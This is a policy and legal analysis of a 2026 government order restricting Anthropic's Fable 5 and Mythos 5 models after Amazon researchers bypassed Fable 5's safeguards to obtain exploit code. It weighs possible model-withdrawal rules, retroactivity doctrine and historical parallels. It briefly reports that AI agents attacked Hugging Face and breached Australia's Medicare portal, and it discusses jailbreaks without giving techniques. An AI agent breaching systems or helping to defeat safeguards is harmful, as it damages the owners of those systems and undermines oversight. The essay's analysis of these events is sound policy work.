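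Companies can benefit too. OpenAI cites its agents' attack on Hugging Face in support of industry-wide standards. It may well be right about the standards, but citing the attack this way also makes it look like a common problem rather than a failure at one company that had missed earlier warnings.

Documents that predate a dispute can help outsiders judge whether someone shaped a rule to fit it. Anthropic says it warned at the launch of Fable 5 that some jailbreaks would get through, so it did not invent that part of its defence after the order. But it published its severity scale only after the order, and the scale gives the lowest grade to any jailbreak with no capability gain, which suits Anthropic's argument about Amazon's finding very well. The government can point out that the president's executive order called for a classified threshold a week before Fable 5 came out, although officials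 finished the framework for applying it only in late July.

### Three rules for the June facts

Suppose Congress asks for a rule on when a developer has to withdraw a model, and receives three proposals:

- **Any-exploit rule.** The developer withdraws the model if anyone bypasses its safeguards and obtains code that exploits a software flaw.
- **Added-capability rule.** The developer withdraws the model only if the bypass gives attackers something they can't get from tools already available.
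- **Powerful-model rule.** Any bypass counts, but only for models above a set level of hacking ability.

The table shows how these rules would apply to the models in the June dispute, assuming that Anthropic's published test results are correct and that the powerful-model rule's threshold is just below Mythos 5.

| Would the developer have to withdraw it? | Any-exploit rule | Added-capability rule | Powerful-model rule |
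|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Only if a bypass of Fable 5 counts against both | No | Only if a bypass of Fable 5 counts against both |
| The eight models Anthropic used for comparison, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Only if users need a bypass to get the code | No | No |

The any-exploit rule could make Anthropic withdraw a model while other developers kept selling models that give the same help. Amazon's researchers had to get around a safeguard because Fable 5 had strict ones. On 12 June Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, but on 30 June it did not say whether those models also wrote the exploit code on a plain request. If they did, the rule would not apply to them, because nobody would have bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could also comply by removing the safeguard. Congress could fix this by applying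 the rule to any model that writes exploit code, but it would then cover even Haiku 4.5.

The White House may have wanted something stricter still. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a Wired report that officials told Anthropic to make Fable completely resistant to jailbreaks. This account is second-hand and wrongly treats Fable as unreleased at the time. If officials made this demand, they later dropped it, since Fable 5 returned with a classifier that sometimes fails to block even Amazon's technique.

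Under the added-capability rule, Anthropic could have kept both models on sale. However, only Anthropic has published the tests behind this result. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. If one of their techniques gave attackers more help, or if the government has better evidence than it has published, Fable 5 could fail under this rule too.

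Anthropic's post on the severity scale gives some support to both the any-exploit and added-capability rules. The post lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block. Amazon's researchers obtained one piece of exploit code, so a safeguard arguably failed to block something on that list. The failure was only "Informational" on the post's severity scale. Anthropic could reply that code demonstrating a minor flaw is part of routine defensive work, but the list doesn't clearly make that exception.

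The powerful-model rule suits the government best, because it explains why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, so Congress could set a threshold that only Mythos 5 and Fable 5's underlying model would exceed. If the threshold were low enough to include GPT-5.5, officials would have to explain why they had not restricted that model too. Whether Fable 5 exceeded the threshold could also depend on whether it was tested with its safeguards on. It has the same abilities as Mythos 5 without them, but Anthropic says it has no unique offensive ability with them, so it could fall below the threshold.

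The administration's unpublished framework may resemble this rule in one respect. Semafor cites a Politico report that the government would vet only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. Under that policy, Kimi K2.7, which is Chinese, and probably Haiku 4.5 would be exempt from review regardless of their capabilities.

The government could therefore adopt the powerful-model rule and claim that Commerce was right, or Anthropic could get its severity scale written into law and claim that Commerce was wrong, though the facts of June would be the same either way. None of these rules would show that export law was the proper tool, or explain why Commerce restricted only foreigners when an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. They also wouldn't address a complaint from Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, who accepts that national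 security requires discretion but objects to "the absence of any meaningful process" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*).

### New reasons for an old decision

A later rule is more likely to match the June order because officials and their allies have given several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, according to iTnews (2026). Sacks wrote about the jailbreak, and a senior official told Lawrence that the cause was Anthropic's "recklessness". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5 itself, which would be a problem with Anthropic's partners rather than with Fable 5's safeguards.

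American courts usually hold an agency to the reasons it had when it acted. The leading case, SEC v. Chenery (1943), was about managers who had bought shares in their own utility company while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, because it thought the courts had long forbidden such purchases. The Supreme Court found that the courts had not forbidden them, declined to uphold the decision on a different ground, and sent the case back.

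The Commission then reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Court upheld the new decision, even though the managers had bought their shares before the Commission announced its standard. An agency can therefore make a new decision with better reasons and may sometimes apply a new principle to past conduct if the benefits outweigh the unfairness.

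The Court applied the same principle in DHS v. Regents (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation to people who had come to the United States as children. Its stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge asked for a fuller explanation, a new secretary added policy reasons. By five votes to four, the Court refused to consider them. The department could defend its original reasons or make a new decision, but it could not use new reasons to support the old decision. If the same principle applied to the June order, Commerce could not defend the order by citing a jailbreak standard from November.

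#### New rules for old conduct

An agency may also try to apply a rule retroactively. In 1981 the Department of Health and Human Services changed how it calculated payments to hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A court struck down the change because the department had not consulted the public properly. In 1984 the department consulted the public, reissued the rule for the earlier period, and made seven hospitals repay more than $2 million. In Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. Commerce would probably face the same obstacle if it issued a public rule this winter and dated it 12 June.

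Congress has more freedom to make laws retroactive, but courts presume that a statute does not attach new legal consequences to past events unless Congress clearly says so. In Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994), a co-worker had sexually harassed a woman, and Congress passed a law allowing damages in such cases while her appeal was pending. The Court applied the presumption and held that she could not use the new law.

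Suppose Congress passes the any-exploit rule in January 2027 and says nothing about earlier conduct. A court would presume that the government can't fine Anthropic for selling Fable 5 in June 2026. The government could still make the company withdraw Fable 5 in February 2027 if a jailbreak worked then, because the rule would apply to the company's conduct that month. If Congress said so clearly, a civil penalty could reach back to June 2026, subject to constitutional limits, but the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

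Congress can also ratify an action, which means approving it after officials took it without proper authority. After the United States took the Philippines from Spain, officials there collected customs duties on American goods without authority from Congress. Importers sued for refunds. In 1906 Congress ratified the collection, and a year later the Supreme Court held that the ratification defeated even lawsuits already under way. Congress could similarly ratify the June order. That would probably settle whether Commerce had power under the statute, but not whether the order violated the Constitution.

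Ratification can be much less explicit. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable, Congress appears to have accepted the agency's power to regulate deemed exports, because it left the practice in place. If Congress passed an AI law without mentioning the June order, the government might later claim that Congress had accepted the order too. A court should probably give that argument little weight, because one unusual letter is not a long-standing practice.

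#### The exemption for export controls

These limits may have little force here. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts the department's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its public consultation and judicial review provisions. The Regents case depended on those judicial review provisions. Chenery predates the Act, so a company could argue that its principle still applies, but the company would first need another legal basis for bringing the case to court.

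It could still claim that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely beyond its powers. Legion's lawsuit includes a claim that Commerce exceeded its powers, but such claims seldom succeed. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared one to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Bowen and Landgraf decisions should be harder to avoid, because they concern what power Congress gave an agency and how courts read statutes.

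Even where these doctrines apply fully, they limit only what the government can do in court, so a minister can still cite a later rule in a speech.

### Bird flu, encryption and telephone companies

Governments have written rules in the middle of similar disputes. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a board that advises the US government recommended that the journals Science and Nature leave out details that could help someone copy the work.

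On 29 March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the revised papers, the government published a policy on dangerous research that it funds. The policy required agencies to look for seven kinds of risky experiment with 15 pathogens and toxins. The pathogens included bird flu, and the experiments included those that make a pathogen easier to transmit. The policy closely matched the disputed work, so anyone could cite it as proof that the concern was reasonable. But it did not settle whether journals should censor finished papers. A day later the board recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper and, by 12 votes to 6, publishing Fouchier's after some clarification.

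The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to Science. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. His employer went to court to establish whether the law had required the licence. A district court ruled for the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. Legion's case could end similarly, since Lutnick lifted the June controls before any judge had ruled on them.

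The dispute over encryption lasted longer. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in April 1996 a federal judge held that source code counts as speech. That November, President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. In his order he answered the judge fairly directly, declaring that the government controlled encryption software for what it could do, not for the information it contained.

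Clinton also declared that encryption exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and that courts could not review this question without exposing secrets. In effect, he rejected an added-capability rule. A government defending the June order could do the same, which would make Anthropic's comparison with weaker models legally irrelevant.

Bernstein won again in 1997 and 1999, but the appeals court withdrew its decision so that more judges could hear the case. In January 2000, before they did, the government relaxed the controls on publicly available source code. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. The government had at first written new rules to defend the licensing system, then abandoned much of it in later rules. No final judgment established whether the State Department had been right in 1992.

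The telephone case is the clearest example of a legislature changing the legal standing of past conduct. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, telephone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In July 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity. Judges had to dismiss a lawsuit if substantial evidence supported the attorney general's certification that, for example, the company had acted on a written request describing the programme as lawful and authorised by the president. A federal judge dismissed most of the cases in 2009.

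Congress gave the companies legal protection, but it did not protect the government or declare that the surveillance had been lawful. The same Act ordered inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to review the programme. In 2009 they criticised the Justice Department for relying on a single lawyer's analysis.

### Rules that go against the government

The encryption case also shows that a later rule can correct an earlier action, and other later rules have condemned the actions that came before them. In 1971 Congress prohibited the government from detaining citizens without an Act of Congress, partly because of the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In 1988 it apologised for the internment and paid survivors $20,000 each. Congress also passed a law in 1978 requiring court approval for much of the surveillance that agencies had carried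 out on their own authority.

A law that grants a new power can even weaken the case for an official who acted before it passed. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, the government could cite it as support for what Commerce tried to do in June, and Anthropic could cite it as a sign that Commerce had lacked the power.

It can also help to include opposing parties among the drafters. If government officials and Anthropic's engineers have to agree on a jailbreak standard, each can object to a threshold chosen only because it suits the other, and the result may vindicate neither. The parties also bring knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. And a rule may match an earlier action because the action was right. The FDA was right to pursue the poisonous elixir, for example, and the 1938 drug law later made that pursuit look sensible.

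But corrections tend to come late and from people with no reputation at stake. Bernstein waited eight years for the rules to change, and survivors of the internment waited more than forty years for an apology. An official who writes a standard within months of her own decision has more reason to defend that decision than a later official would.

### Tests of good faith

Outsiders can check how a rule was written and how it works, even though they can't know its drafters' motives. A rule is more trustworthy if it applies only to future conduct and treats comparable models alike, and if its drafters weren't involved in the dispute. Somebody should also review the original decision separately, so that the new rule isn't used to decide whether that decision was justified.

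No standard published since June has done all of this.

| Document | Future conduct only? | Comparable models treated alike? | Drafters outside the dispute? | Separate review of the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scale | Yes | Yes, if developers use the same tools for comparison | No | No review of the June order |
| *Key Practices* of NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, by METR after the July attack |
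| White House framework | Unknown | Apparently not | Unknown | No review of the June order |
| Australia's planned AI law | Presumably, but no draft yet | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, after the Medicare breach |

#### Future conduct

The scale and the practices pass this test easily because they are voluntary. Lutnick's letter of 30 June is more troublesome because Commerce might treat a new jailbreak standard as the change in circumstances that lets it reimpose the licence requirement. The department could reasonably apply the standard to Fable 5 from then on if Anthropic had time to comply and other developers had to meet it too. It should not treat Fable 5's release in June as a breach of a standard that did not yet exist.

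#### Comparable models

Just Security wrote in June that it was unclear why Commerce had restricted only Anthropic's models. It suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps needed to deal with it, and how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses. Commerce appears to have published none of this. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that officials negotiated the terms of withdrawal privately, which leaves no clear guidance for the next company. Before adopting a jailbreak rule, a regulator could run Amazon's technique on every leading model and publish which ones the rule would have stopped.

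The same test applies to rules about agents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the administration acted in October after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. A reporting duty that follows one company's disclosures is fair only if it also covers companies like OpenAI and Google, whose agents have caused similar trouble. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to disclose less.

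#### Outside drafters

Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, so neither of the main jailbreak scales comes from outsiders. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum gives capability gain the most weight. That weighting is close to the added-capability rule and to Anthropic's position in June. Public comments could still change the scale, but the Forum decides which ones to accept.

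Government bodies aren't entirely detached either. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, so its successor, CAISSI, would have to judge a dispute in which it took part. ExecutiveGov notes that members of a NIST consortium's task group on agents gave feedback for the *Key Practices*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help create practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it has an earlier judgement to defend.

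Excluding everyone connected to the dispute would leave few people who understand the technology. It would be better to let the parties give evidence and have others choose the threshold. A regulator could give the people choosing twenty disguised jailbreak reports from several companies, and ask which ones should lead to a suspension before telling them where Amazon's finding falls. Some would recognise Amazon's case, but having to judge the other nineteen would make it harder to set the threshold to suit that case.

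#### A separate review

Australia is the closest example for this part of the test, though the disputed action there was by OpenAI's agents, not the government. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that on 10 November the government announced plans for compulsory security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. The same day, it released 18 recommendations from a review of the agents' breach of the Medicare portal. The prime minister's department led the review, and several agencies took part. The reviewers weren't neutral, because they worked for the government whose system had been breached, but readers can compare their recommendations with the proposed rules to see which rules the incident supports.

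The United States has no published equivalent for the June order, and the accord of 29 September doesn't provide one. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the companies' commitments but criticizes them for leaving unclear when, how and on what grounds the government can intervene.

The Commerce Department's inspector general could do the review, or Congress could order one as it did for the surveillance programme in 2008. The reviewers would need access to CAISI's assessment, Amazon's report and any intelligence about foreign users. They would ask what officials knew on 12 June, which legal power those officials relied on, and whether they had checked other models. The reviewers should not ask whether the order would meet a standard written later. They might find that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to restrict but that Commerce had no power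 to restrict it, or that Commerce had the power but used it on weak evidence.
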